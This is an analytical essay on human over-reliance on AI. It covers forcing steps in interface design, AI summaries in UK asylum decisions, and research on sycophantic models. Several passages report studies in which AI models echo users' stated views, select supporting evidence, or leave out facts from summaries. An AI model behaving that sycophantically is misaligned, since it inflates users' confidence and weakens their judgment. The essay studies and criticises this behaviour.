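Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people over-rely on AI because they seldom think through each recommendation. They instead form a general impression of the AI's competence and apply it to each case, a habit that ordinary AI tools do little to interrupt. Explanations do not necessarily help, because people can treat the presence of an explanation as a further sign of competence. Buçinca and her colleagues proposed forcing steps, an idea they took from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis make doctors consider alternatives. An AI tool can ask people for their own answer first, make them wait for its answer, or show it only on request.

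On this account, timing matters because a panel member who has already seen the AI's verdict only has to decide whether to object, rather than work out a verdict herself. Format matters for much the same reason. If the AI sets out the relevant considerations without a recommendation, she has to draw the conclusion herself, an approach that Gajos and Lena Mamykina explored in 2022. The same three people, with the same AI and the same forty files, might therefore think hard or hardly at all, depending on whether they see the ranking before they open the files or after each of them has scored every application.

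Shaw and Nave describe surrender as a challenge for design and education, and they expect people to deliberate more when an AI's output surprises them or is harder to process. They suggest designing tools to show how uncertain an answer is. *The calculator analogy* (2026) gives users part of the responsibility. It argues that they need patience, humility and vigilance, and that designers should encourage these qualities with features such as reflective questions.

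A thought experiment in Pritchard's 2018 paper suggests one limit to what such features can do. He imagines a device that questions its user whenever she shows signs of judging automatically, until responding to it becomes second nature. The device is in effect a portable forcing step. On Pritchard's account of virtue, it could help train her, but she would also have to value careful judgment and keep it up herself. Otherwise, she might stop judging carefully as soon as she switched to a tool without the prompts.

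Bainbridge describes a simpler failure. A classic way to keep operators attentive was to have them log their instrument readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A panel member could likewise type in a careless score just to unlock the AI's ranking. A required step will make her think only if it is hard to complete without thinking.

### Where the views part

The three views lead to different expectations on six questions.

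| Question | Displacement | Division of labour | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do secretarial tasks carry judgment? | Yes, because the AI's selection and ordering settle part of the decision | Some, but people keep the judgments that matter most | More if people see the AI's ordering before forming their own |
| Does asking for confirmation test a judgment? | Rarely, because a yes ends the thinking | Yes, if the AI is accurate and makes different mistakes from the person | Only if the request leads the AI to look for faults |
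| Do people defer more than accuracy warrants? | Yes, because confident answers discourage checking | Not by much, because people learn which sources to trust | Yes by default, but less if they answer first |
| Does effort fall or move? | It falls | It moves to more valuable parts of the task | It falls if a finished answer comes first |
| Do losses last? | Yes, and they may spread to general habits of thought | Mainly in skills that people no longer use | Yes if people only receive answers, less if they work through the problem |
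| Can design prevent losses? | Only in part, because people also need practice without AI | Often there is little to prevent, and extra steps cost attention | Yes, if the steps make people think |

Some findings would fit more than one view. Displacement and a good division of labour would both lower people's effort on the part of the task that the AI does, so researchers also need to find out where the saved effort goes. It may not go anywhere useful. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) argues that people who switch from producing work to evaluating AI output lose some awareness of the situation and then find evaluation more demanding. They could work as hard as before and understand less.

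High follow rates are ambiguous too, because someone who took Zagzebski's advice and someone who had surrendered would both nearly always follow a highly accurate AI. The two should differ when the AI becomes less accurate, or is accurate on only some subjects. The person who defers for good reasons should then follow it less often, provided she can tell that its accuracy has changed.

Both the displacement and the division-of-labour views allow for some lasting loss. The concern about students in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* is based on learning research, which links active effort during study to more durable knowledge. Cash and colleagues also expect particular skills to suffer. The views differ on how widespread the loss is and on whether people still need what they have lost. A panel loses very little by forgetting how to format a table, but if its members can no longer tell a sound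 research plan from a weak one, they cannot check the AI that now makes that judgement for them.

Confirmation requests are particularly difficult for the design view. A common forcing step is to have people answer before they see the AI's view, and a panel asking for confirmation has already done that. But if the panel tells the AI which five projects it chose, a sycophantic AI can simply agree. To test its choice properly, the panel would have to write it down and ask the AI to assess the applications without revealing it.

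## Whether summarising and ordering leave the judgment with the person

The three views differ first on whether secretarial tasks involve judgment. On the grant panel, the AI's summaries and ranking could determine which projects can win, no matter how long the members argue afterwards.

### How an application can lose before anyone reads it

Suppose one of the 40 applications proposes a mobile dental clinic. On page 14, a hospital promises to cover the running costs after the first year. The AI's summary omits this promise, and the panel marks the project down because it seems likely to run out of money. The members have little chance of noticing the omission, because a one-page summary looks the same whether or not an important fact is missing.

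The AI can also change the reader's impression while keeping every fact. "The team has never managed a budget of this size" and "the team is ready for its first large budget" could describe the same applicants.

A ranking doesn't show how close the applications' scores are. If the AI scores the tenth application at 71.2 and the eleventh at 71.0, the difference is probably meaningless. Yet a panel that reads only the top ten in full might spend an hour on the tenth and no time on the eleventh.

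A flawed summary does the most harm when nobody opens the file. Suppose 9% of the summaries are flawed, the rate that specialists found in the British government pilot described below. Then 40 summaries would include 3.6 flawed ones on average. If the flaws fall evenly across the ranking, about 0.9 would be among the ten files the panel reads and 2.7 among the thirty it doesn't. If each summary independently has a 9% chance of being flawed, there is a 94% chance that at least one of those thirty is.

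Most of these flaws would do no harm, because most of the thirty applications would have lost anyway. Flaws matter more in the summaries of the five applications that the panel would have chosen after reading everything, and there is a 38% chance that at least one of those summaries is flawed. The chance that a flaw loses one of the five its grant is probably lower, since some flaws are trivial and others make the application look better.

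Assuming an even spread is also optimistic. When a summary hides a weakness, the application tends to move up into the top ten, where the panel will read the file and may catch the mistake, but when a summary hides a strength, the application tends to drop among the files that nobody opens. Reading the top ten is therefore much more likely to catch an overrated application than an underrated one.

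### Summaries that change the tone

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often AI summaries change the tone of a text. The team, at UC San Diego, had six language models summarise 1,000 Amazon product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases on average.

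An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks down the changes by direction for the first four models. In reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, so the models played down praise more often than they added it. In interviews, most changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions.

Some of the measured changes are probably labelling errors. Alessa and colleagues told their peer reviewers that GPT-4o-mini matched customers' star ratings on 92% of 500 reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of texts at random, about 15% of pairs of text and summary would get different labels even if no summary changed the tone. Three of the six models scored close to that rate on reviews, between 14.5% and 16%. Labelling errors probably account for less than 15%, because the labeller would tend to make the same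 mistake about a text and its summary.

Other changes are defensible. In one example from the paper, a buyer likes a tablet's apps and design but finds the storage too small and is returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, but a shopper might well find the summary more useful.

The team also tested whether a changed tone affects choices. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes how 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or AI summaries of those reviews. Those who read summaries said they would buy in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The gap is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms, though the university reported it as "32% more likely". People were also willing to pay 4.5% more for the same product after reading a summary.

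This is good evidence that changing a summary's tone can change a choice, but it tells us little about how often that happens. The team picked extreme cases, where a model had turned a neutral or negative review positive. Among the first four models, only about 4% of reviews changed in this way. If those summaries had the full effect and all the others had none, intended purchases would rise by little more than one percentage point overall.

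In Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, first author Abeer Alessa suggests that the effect could be more extreme with health documents or school admissions. That is possible, but an admissions officer also has more reason than a headset buyer to open the original. As one peer reviewer pointed out, the study did not include human summarisers. A human assistant who condensed forty applications would also change the tone of some.

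All six models are now old or small, but the study gives some reason to doubt that current ones would do better. Its two newest models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-4B, changed the label in 42% and 46% of interviews, compared with 22% to 26% for the four older ones. They also favoured the beginning of a text more. The team measured this by splitting each original into thirds and calculating how close in meaning the summary was to each part. Summaries were closer to the first third than to the middle, by a set margin, in 13% to 24% of cases for the two newer models and 4% to 8% for the older ones. The team acknowledged that the margin was arbitrary, but it was the same for every model.

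A more recent, informal test suggests that omissions are harder to eliminate than errors. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, mentions trying four chatbots on health questions in October 2026 and finding "the errors gone and the omissions still there". The chatbots were answering questions, not summarising. But if the same holds for summaries, readers will see fewer errors they could notice, while almost as many omissions will escape them.

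Asking for neutrality hardly helped in the UC San Diego study. The team told one model, Llama-3-8B, not to omit any part of the text or alter its sentiment. With that instruction, the model's rate of changed labels rose from 14.5% to 15.2% on reviews and fell from 21.9% to 21.0% on interviews. The team tried 18 remedies, and none worked for every model and every problem.

### Summaries of many documents

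When an AI condenses many documents into one summary, it also determines how much each one counts. Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, studied this on Amazon, which has shown shoppers AI summaries of customer reviews since August 2023. Amazon's system first finds the keywords that reviews mention most often. It then assesses the sentiment of each keyword using only the reviews that mention it, and a small language model turns the results into a paragraph. Unlike an average star rating, which counts every review equally, this procedure ignores reviews that raise unusual points.

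Summaries that favour common keywords also favour fake reviews, because people paid to praise a product they may hardly have used tend to mention the same general merits. Zhai and Ching found that products more likely to have fake reviews received more positive summaries, even after accounting for ratings and category. This pattern disappeared among expensive products, for which fake reviews cost sellers more, and that makes other explanations less likely.

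After Amazon introduced the summaries, the sales ranks of products likely to have fake reviews improved by around 20%, while those of products that Amazon sells itself worsened by around 10%. Other changes on the site could have contributed. Zhai and Ching also expect that making the current method more accurate would worsen the bias, because it would get better at finding common themes. A grant panel would run a similar risk if it asked an AI for the main themes in two hundred letters of support, many of them based on a template from the applicant.

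Summaries also change what people look at. Zhai and Ching cite research by Wang, Tong and Dong (2025), who found that shoppers with AI summaries bought more often and explored more products instead of reading more reviews. Defenders of division of labour would expect this shift, but it also leaves fewer people reading the reviews that would reveal a bad summary.

### What people do with an ordered list

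Experiments on ordering have to separate the effect of an item's position from that of its quality, since good rankings put good items first. Raluca Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, did this with data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some users hotels in a random order. People were more likely to click on hotels near the top, but once they had clicked on a hotel, its position didn't affect whether they booked it.

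On this evidence, an ordering mainly affects which options people examine, and they then judge those options on their merits. The AI's ranking would therefore have little effect on the judgments of a panel that opens all forty files. But a hotel list differs from an AI's verdict on quality. A panel member who knows that an AI ranked a project 31st "from strongest to weakest" may read the file looking for faults. The hotel data cannot rule out that the order could affect her judgment in this way even after she opens the file.

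### Britain's asylum interviews

British asylum caseworkers now use AI summaries in decisions where a missing fact could send someone back to danger. One tool at the Home office, the interior ministry, summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. Another searches and summarises official information about applicants' home countries. Both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns against the tools.

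The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of the summariser in two eight-week phases in 2024. Sixty caseworkers used it in the first phase and 45 in the second, with a comparison group of 15 each time. By the caseworkers' own records, those with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review a transcript, which implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one.

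Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. Only 26 caseworkers answered a survey after the first phase, and about six of them (23%) said they were not fully confident in the summaries. Most (77%) found the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. Some complained that it didn't show where in the transcript its statements came from. The designers had left references out of the pilot to keep the tool simple.

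The Home Office reviewed a sample of decisions from both groups with its usual quality assurance tool. Reviewers upheld a similar share in each group and did not link any of the failures to the summaries. The Home Office concluded that the summary tool had not affected the quality of decisions.

However, the pilot was a weak test of over-reliance, because caseworkers received only summaries that had passed a specialist's check and so had few mistakes to catch. The Home Office relied on eleven interviews for this tool, and no interviewee felt that a summary had influenced a decision. This doesn't rule out over-reliance, because people who had surrendered in Shaw and Nave's sense would probably say the same.

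The meaning of the 23 minutes saved is also disputed. Alex Norris (2026), the responsible minister, told Parliament in *Asylum*, a written answer, that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Illingworth objects that the time saved would otherwise be spent reading transcripts, so caseworkers save it only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. A more charitable explanation is that the summary helps caseworkers read faster. Those in the pilot described it as a refresher that oriented them in the case, and someone who knows the outline of a story can read the same fifty pages more quickly. The recorded times fit both explanations. A record of which pages each caseworker opened, and for how long, would help distinguish between them.

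The summariser went into operation on 27 April 2026, and specialists have since checked only a small sample of its output. The Electronic Immigration Network's article *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives the results, and Illingworth describes the criteria for failing a summary.

| | 2024 pilot | April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All, before use | 203, against an estimated 70,000 cases |
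| Grounds for failing a summary | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for getting oriented in the case, or a low score for factual consistency |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at first review; 15% after a second |

The newer failure rates are higher than the pilot's (significantly higher, according to Open Rights Group), but they measure something different because the criteria have changed. A summary can now fail for being unhelpful even if it is accurate. Specialists now also score whether a summary left out the most important facts, but a low score on this doesn't make it fail. A summary that is consistent with the transcript and useful for orientation could therefore pass even if it omits a key event, so the newer rates may not count the omissions that matter most to a claimant.

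Open Rights Group also criticises the Home Office for checking only about 0.3% of summaries. A random sample of 203 is large enough to estimate the rate of first-review failures, which would lie roughly between 17% and 28%. But in the pilot, specialists stopped bad summaries from reaching caseworkers, and checking so small a share does almost nothing to prevent that. If the 15% rate held across all 70,000 cases, and each had a summary, caseworkers would have received about 10,000 summaries that specialists would fail. Illingworth reports that the inbox for reporting problems received seven messages in four months. Caseworkers may have noticed many more problems and relied on the transcript instead of reporting them, but so few messages give no reassurance that they notice.

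Claimants could often spot an omission immediately, because they know what they said. But they don't see the summary, and the Home Office doesn't tell them that AI was involved. This was central to a legal opinion by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, which Open Rights Group commissioned and published in March 2026. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*, the barristers thought that not telling claimants was likely to be unlawful, because fairness requires that they can see and correct the summaries.

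Their other arguments bear more directly on who makes the judgment. Caseworkers must take all relevant evidence into account, and the barristers saw "a significant risk" that those who rely on summaries will overlook some of it or base a decision on an error of fact. Both tools write new text instead of only indexing the old, so they may "filter out" crucial information. The opinion also argues that the Home Office may have a heightened duty to investigate the tools' accuracy and their effect on decisions before using them, and it raises breaches of data protection and equality law. The opinion is advice that a campaign group paid for, not a court ruling. *Home Office use of AI in asylum decision-making at significant risk*, from Jackson's own chambers, Doughty Street, is more cautious and says only that there is a significant risk the use is unlawful.

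According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the Home Office maintains that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy. A spokesperson said the tools "cannot be used in isolation and do not make decisions on claims." The department also says it monitors their performance regularly and has committed to publishing updated evaluations. By late October, the independent inspector of borders and immigration had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections, but had not confirmed an investigation. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, and had found no plans for an independent audit.

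The Home Office's reply accurately describes who signs the decision, but it does not show how much of the transcript informed that decision. Norris told Parliament that a routine quality check covers whether caseworkers considered all the documents. However, an auditor would find it hard to tell from a completed decision whether the caseworker read page 37 or only a summary of it.

### When the law treats preparation as low-risk

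Older research on automation gives some support to the idea that preparing material is safer than recommending a choice. Onnasch and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments, ranking automation on a scale from acquiring information to acting on a decision. With more automation, people performed better while it worked and tended to report a lower workload, but they were less aware of the situation and coped worse when it failed. These problems seemed most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action.

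The comparison with AI summaries is imperfect. An operator whose display highlights a dangerous trend can often still see the raw readings beside it. To check a summary, a caseworker has to find the passage in a long transcript, and in the pilot she had no reference to it. If she doesn't look, even a tool that only analyses information has selected the facts she bases her decision on.

The European Union's AI Act relies on a similar boundary. It lists high-risk uses of AI, including filtering job applications and helping authorities examine asylum claims, and places extra duties on the companies that supply such systems. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions. Two of these are that it performs only "a narrow procedural task",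 such as sorting incoming documents into categories or detecting duplicate applications, or that it performs "a preparatory task" to an assessment. The Act's recitals give indexing, searching, text processing and translation as examples of preparatory tasks. The other two conditions cover tools that improve work a person has already completed and tools that look for departures from past patterns of decisions.

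The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance or behaviour. An AI that ranked forty job applicants from strongest to weakest would usually do this, so its supplier could hardly call it clerical help. A tool that only detected duplicates would probably qualify for the exemption, and none of the evidence here suggests that it shouldn't.

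Summaries are hard to classify. The Act doesn't bind the Home Office, but a company supplying a similar tool to an EU country could argue that condensing a transcript is text processing, and therefore preparatory. The evidence from Britain and San Diego counts against assuming that such a tool has no material influence. A summary can change the tone of the material or omit a decisive fact before the person assesses it. How much influence the summary has depends largely on whether that person reads the original, which the supplier doesn't control. The same tool could be preparatory when a caseworker reads all fifty pages, but come close to deciding the claim when a caseworker doesn't.

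The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of high-risk and exempt systems by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed the deadline. The Act originally set August 2026 for the high-risk duties to begin, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them for the listed uses, to December 2027 at the latest. Suppliers who claim the exemption must document their reasons before putting a system on the market. Suppliers of a summariser could most usefully document how often users open the original and, when they do, how many omissions planted as a test they catch.

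## Whether asking an AI to confirm a judgment tests it

A panel can read all forty files in full and still choose badly, so asking an AI for a second opinion before sending the decision letters seems sensible. If the AI approves the panel's five projects, the members will probably feel more confident. How much more confident they should be depends on how often the AI would also approve a bad choice.

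### What a yes is worth

Suppose a panel member has to answer a question with two possible answers, such as whether an applicant can finish a project within budget. She is right with probability p. The AI on its own would be right with probability q, and its mistakes are independent of hers. But she tells the AI her answer first. With probability s the AI repeats her answer, and otherwise it gives the answer it would have reached alone.

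If she is right, the AI agrees either by echoing her or by working out the right answer itself, which has a total probability of s + (1 − s)q. If she is wrong, it agrees by echoing her or by making the same mistake, with a total probability of s + (1 − s)(1 − q). Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that she is right, given that the AI agrees:

P(right given agreement) = p[s + (1 − s)q] / (p[s + (1 − s)q] + (1 − p)[s + (1 − s)(1 − q)])

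The table shows the results if she is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%.

| Echo rate (s) | How often the AI agrees | She is right when it agrees | She is right when it disagrees | Right overall if she switches whenever it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 90% | 37% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 78% | 37% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% | Never happens | 70% |

If the AI echoes her half the time but she assumes it is independent, then when it agrees she will feel 90% sure and be right 78% of the time. Its disagreement is still as informative as an independent AI's, because echoing never produces disagreement, but it happens on 19% of questions instead of 38%. She should therefore take disagreement seriously even from an AI she knows is agreeable, but discount its agreement.

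In this example, the AI's echoing never makes her less accurate than she was alone. It does harm if her extra confidence leads her to skip a check she would otherwise have made, such as asking a colleague or reopening the file.

Shared errors also weaken a yes. For instance, a polished application might mislead both her and the AI. As an extreme case, suppose the AI never echoes her and is still right on 80 of 100 questions, but all 20 of its mistakes are on questions she also gets wrong. It agrees with her 70 right answers and 20 of her 30 wrong ones, so when it says yes, she is right 78% of the time. That is no better than a yes from the AI that echoes her on half the questions. Hiding her answer from the AI would prevent echoing but not shared errors.

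Independent agreement is stronger evidence when there are more ways to be wrong. If there were five options and mistakes were spread evenly over the four wrong ones, she would be right 97% of the time when an AI that never echoed her answer agreed with it. If the AI echoed her half the time, she would be right 80% of the time when it agreed.

### How readily current models agree

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on one set of survey questions. If those views were evenly split between two sides, an AI that ignored them would match half of them, so 71.7% would correspond to an echo rate of about 0.43. When Naveed and Fain instructed the model to put accuracy before agreement, the figure fell to 54.8%, or an echo rate of about 0.1. On factual questions where a simulated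 user kept pushing a different answer, the same instruction raised the model's accuracy from its default of 59.6% to 81.9%.

The wording of the request matters too. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models, some released as late as early October 2026, on 20 personal decisions such as what to name a cat. Models could reply only yes or no, and he asked about both options in each decision so that a model's preference for one would cancel out. On average, models said yes 48% of the time to "Is Luna the better choice?", 41% of the time to "Luna is the better choice, right?" and 68% of the time to "Luna is the better choice, maybe?"

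Newer models agree less often when a user asks for confirmation with "right?" than when the question is neutral. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed slightly more often with "right?", while GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 percentage points less often and Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often. But stating the preference outright, as in "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", raised agreement by 24 points on average, and did so in 105 of the 106 models. The newer models' lower agreement therefore seems to be a response to the word "right?" more than to the user's preference. A panel that announces its five projects and then asks for an opinion is using much the same wording as the cat owner who has settled on Luna.

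One-word answers to questions of taste are an artificial test, since a full reply might agree and still mention problems. Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026), in *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, studied full replies where a wrong answer could be dangerous. They asked 14 models available in 2025 about 30 cancer treatments, half of them unproven alternatives. Conversations were unsafe 14.4% of the time when the question implied a mistaken belief, for example that an alternative therapy worked or that a standard treatment didn't, compared with 5.1% when the implied belief fitted the evidence. The three best models gave unsafe responses in under 1% of conversations, and the two worst in more than a third.

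Some of this effect comes from models following instructions rather than confirming a user's judgment. Each set of questions ended with a request to write promotional content saying the treatment was effective or ineffective, and such content appeared in 105 of the 111 conversations with the most serious failures. Models actively endorsed something harmful in 43 of the 111. They were better at correcting a user who wrongly credited them with a recommendation when that user held the mistaken belief.

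*FramingQA* (2026) reports a related weakness in nine open models tested on questions about law, medicine, finance and simulated robots. A model could score well on each wording of a question and still change its answer between wordings, even though the facts were the same.

One explanation for such agreement is that models treat users as people seeking comfort. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked several older models to describe what a user probably wanted. For questions about personal conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the answers. The team also showed people messages that implicitly asked for reassurance. When the message was for another person, participants thought in 94% of cases that the writer mainly wanted reassurance or empathy. When they imagined sending it to an AI, they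 expected that kind of reply in 58% of cases and objective information in the rest. A user may therefore receive reassurance and mistake it for an assessment.

It is unclear whether models are becoming less sycophantic overall. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, though overly discouraging replies had become slightly more common. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 54 models the same 60 messages from people leaning one way on a decision. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant trend among models released since 2024. These results are compatible because they measure different things. A model could stop endorsing plain mistakes and still select its arguments to suit the user.

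### Growing surer without getting closer to the truth

Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that this kind of selection can mislead even someone who weighs evidence perfectly. Their ideal reasoner has evidence that makes some explanations more probable than others. She picks one at random, with each explanation's chance equal to its probability, and tells the AI which she picked. An unbiased source would show her examples from the world, and as these accumulated, they would favour whichever explanation predicted them best. A sycophantic AI shows her examples that fit the explanation she named. She doesn't know this, so she updates her beliefs as if the examples came from an unbiased source.

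Suppose 100 people all think explanation A is 70% likely and explanation B is 30% likely. Seventy of them tell the AI they believe A, and thirty say B. One kind of example occurs 80% of the time if A is true and 20% of the time if B is true. The AI generates each person's example from the explanation that person named, so 62 people see this kind of example and 38 see another kind. By Bayes' theorem, the 62 now think A is 90% likely, and the 38 think it is 37% likely. The average is still 70%, whichever explanation is true, so the group has learned nothing. But someone who keeps naming A and sees an example typical of A three times in a row ends up 99% sure of it.

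This argument requires the person to be unaware of how the AI selects its examples, since someone who knew would give them no weight. It doesn't require wishful thinking or flattery. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes another model in which an ideal reasoner fares worse, because each validation leads her to propose a bolder version of her idea.

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people with an adapted version of a puzzle that Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule behind them. People often guess something too narrow, such as "increases by 2", and then try only numbers that fit the guess. In the adapted puzzle, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be correct. Between rounds, an AI based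 on GPT-5.1 gave them new numbers. Each participant used one of five versions of the AI.

| Version | What the AI did after a guess | People who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Showed even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Showed numbers that broke the guess, such as 2-8-14 for "increases by 2" | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Praised the person's thinking, with no instructions about which numbers to show | 11.8% |
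| Confirming | Showed numbers that fitted the guess, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
| Default | Ran the game with no instructions about which numbers to show | 5.9% |

Confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale among people who used the default chatbot and by 9.5 points among those who used the confirming version. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming version and by 56.8 with random numbers. About 70% of people in the random group never found the rule, so for most of them losing confidence was the right response. Among people who failed to find the rule, confidence still rose by 10.5 points with the confirming version, while it fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming version.

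The fivefold difference between random numbers and the default chatbot is the most secure result. The difference between the confirming and disconfirming versions could be chance. Dropout was also uneven. In the random group, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. If frustrated people left, random numbers would look more helpful than they were. But even if one in six of the random group had left before giving a final guess, and all of them would have failed, the discovery rate would still be about 25%. Likewise, if the missing people's confidence had not changed, the average fall in confidence would be about 48 points.

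A more serious limitation is that every group used an AI. People who do Wason's puzzle alone also tend to look for confirmation, so using the default chatbot may have been no worse than working alone. The random numbers helped because the experimenters knew the rule and chose numbers that fitted it. A grant panel has nobody who already knows which projects will succeed.

### What agreeable answers do to people's certainty

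The same pattern appears in political conversations, which carry more emotion than number puzzles. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on topics such as gun control. Participants who talked briefly with a chatbot that validated their views became more extreme and more certain, while those whose chatbot challenged them became less so. Participants considered the validating chatbot unbiased and the challenging one highly biased, so they would be poor judges of how much to discount a chatbot's agreement.

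*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a third experiment that separated chatbots that offered facts from those that only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the increase in people's certainty, while validation accounted for their enjoyment. This fits the number puzzle, where praise without instructions about the numbers did less to prevent discovery than numbers chosen to fit the guess. A user who notices and discounts flattery may therefore miss the reply's choice of what to mention, which is more influential.

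In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study of personal conflicts, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair the conflict. It also left them more convinced that they were right, as Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports. In the most realistic of these experiments, described in the study's 2025 preprint, participants discussed a past conflict of their own with the AI over eight rounds.

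Both teams found their effects mainly by comparing chatbots they had instructed to behave differently. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Cheng and colleagues did not compare the sycophantic AI with no AI, so the experiments show that agreeable advice is worse than franker advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. They also note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes from standard models without special instructions. However, Cheng and colleagues checked that their sycophantic AI endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, so its behaviour was not exaggerated.

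People may also not enjoy a real test of their opinions. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of their chatbot. People who talked to the version that put accuracy first were more likely to lose confidence than those with the default version, but they rated it less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, though with about 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Making the chatbot more sycophantic than the default did not improve its ratings, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found such a chatbot slightly less useful. Companies may already have made their chatbots about as agreeable as users like, which is more agreeable than a good test would be.

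### When the AI makes the same mistake

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) studied shared errors among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a real image-recognition system that made its own mistakes. It never received the experts' first estimates, so it could not copy them.

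The team analysed how much the AI's figure and the expert's first estimate each contributed to the final estimate when both of the expert's estimates were wrong. When the AI's figure was more than 15 percentage points from the first estimate, its weight was 0.43 and the first estimate's was 0.47. When the AI's figure was closer and wrong in the same direction, its weight rose to 0.60 and the first estimate's fell to 0.25. Experts were also more confident in these cases, averaging 3.87 out of 5 compared with 3.24. With a ten-second timer, they moved further towards the AI's figure overall, and its closeness to their first estimate mattered somewhat less.

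It makes sense to become more confident when two independent estimates agree. But the experts could not tell an AI that shared their mistake from one that confirmed the truth. The weights are less certain than they appear, because it is hard to separate the influence of two figures that are close together. The team also counted a close match only if the final estimate was wrong in the same direction as the other two, which excludes experts who moved away from the shared mistake and got the answer right.

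Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study by Rosenbacke, in which doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with help from an AI. Almost none changed a wrong diagnosis when the AI confirmed it, and such cases made up two thirds of all errors. These doctors were wrong before they saw the AI's answer, so the result is not strong evidence against asking. In the extreme example of shared errors above, a panel member who always follows the AI's objections cuts her mistakes from 30 to 20, and the AI has confirmed all 20. An AI can therefore help even when it has confirmed a high share of the remaining errors. To judge whether the AI in Rosenbacke's study helped, we would also need to know how many wrong diagnoses it led doctors to correct and how many right ones it led them to abandon.

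### Second opinions that change people's minds

In another study that Rosbach and colleagues cite, pathologists looking for dividing cells used an algorithm as a second rater and could accept or reject its findings. They were more accurate and agreed with each other more when they used it. But the algorithm had no information about which answer they hoped for, unlike a chatbot whose user has just announced a choice.

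Conlon and Schwardmann tested that harder case with 1,510 US adults and 30 kinds of decision, ranging from estimating a tax bill to dividing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided without help or first chatted for a few minutes with a chatbot, which was either a default version or a more sycophantic one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The suggested opening message stated that leaning. About 62% of the considerations the default chatbot raised supported it, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

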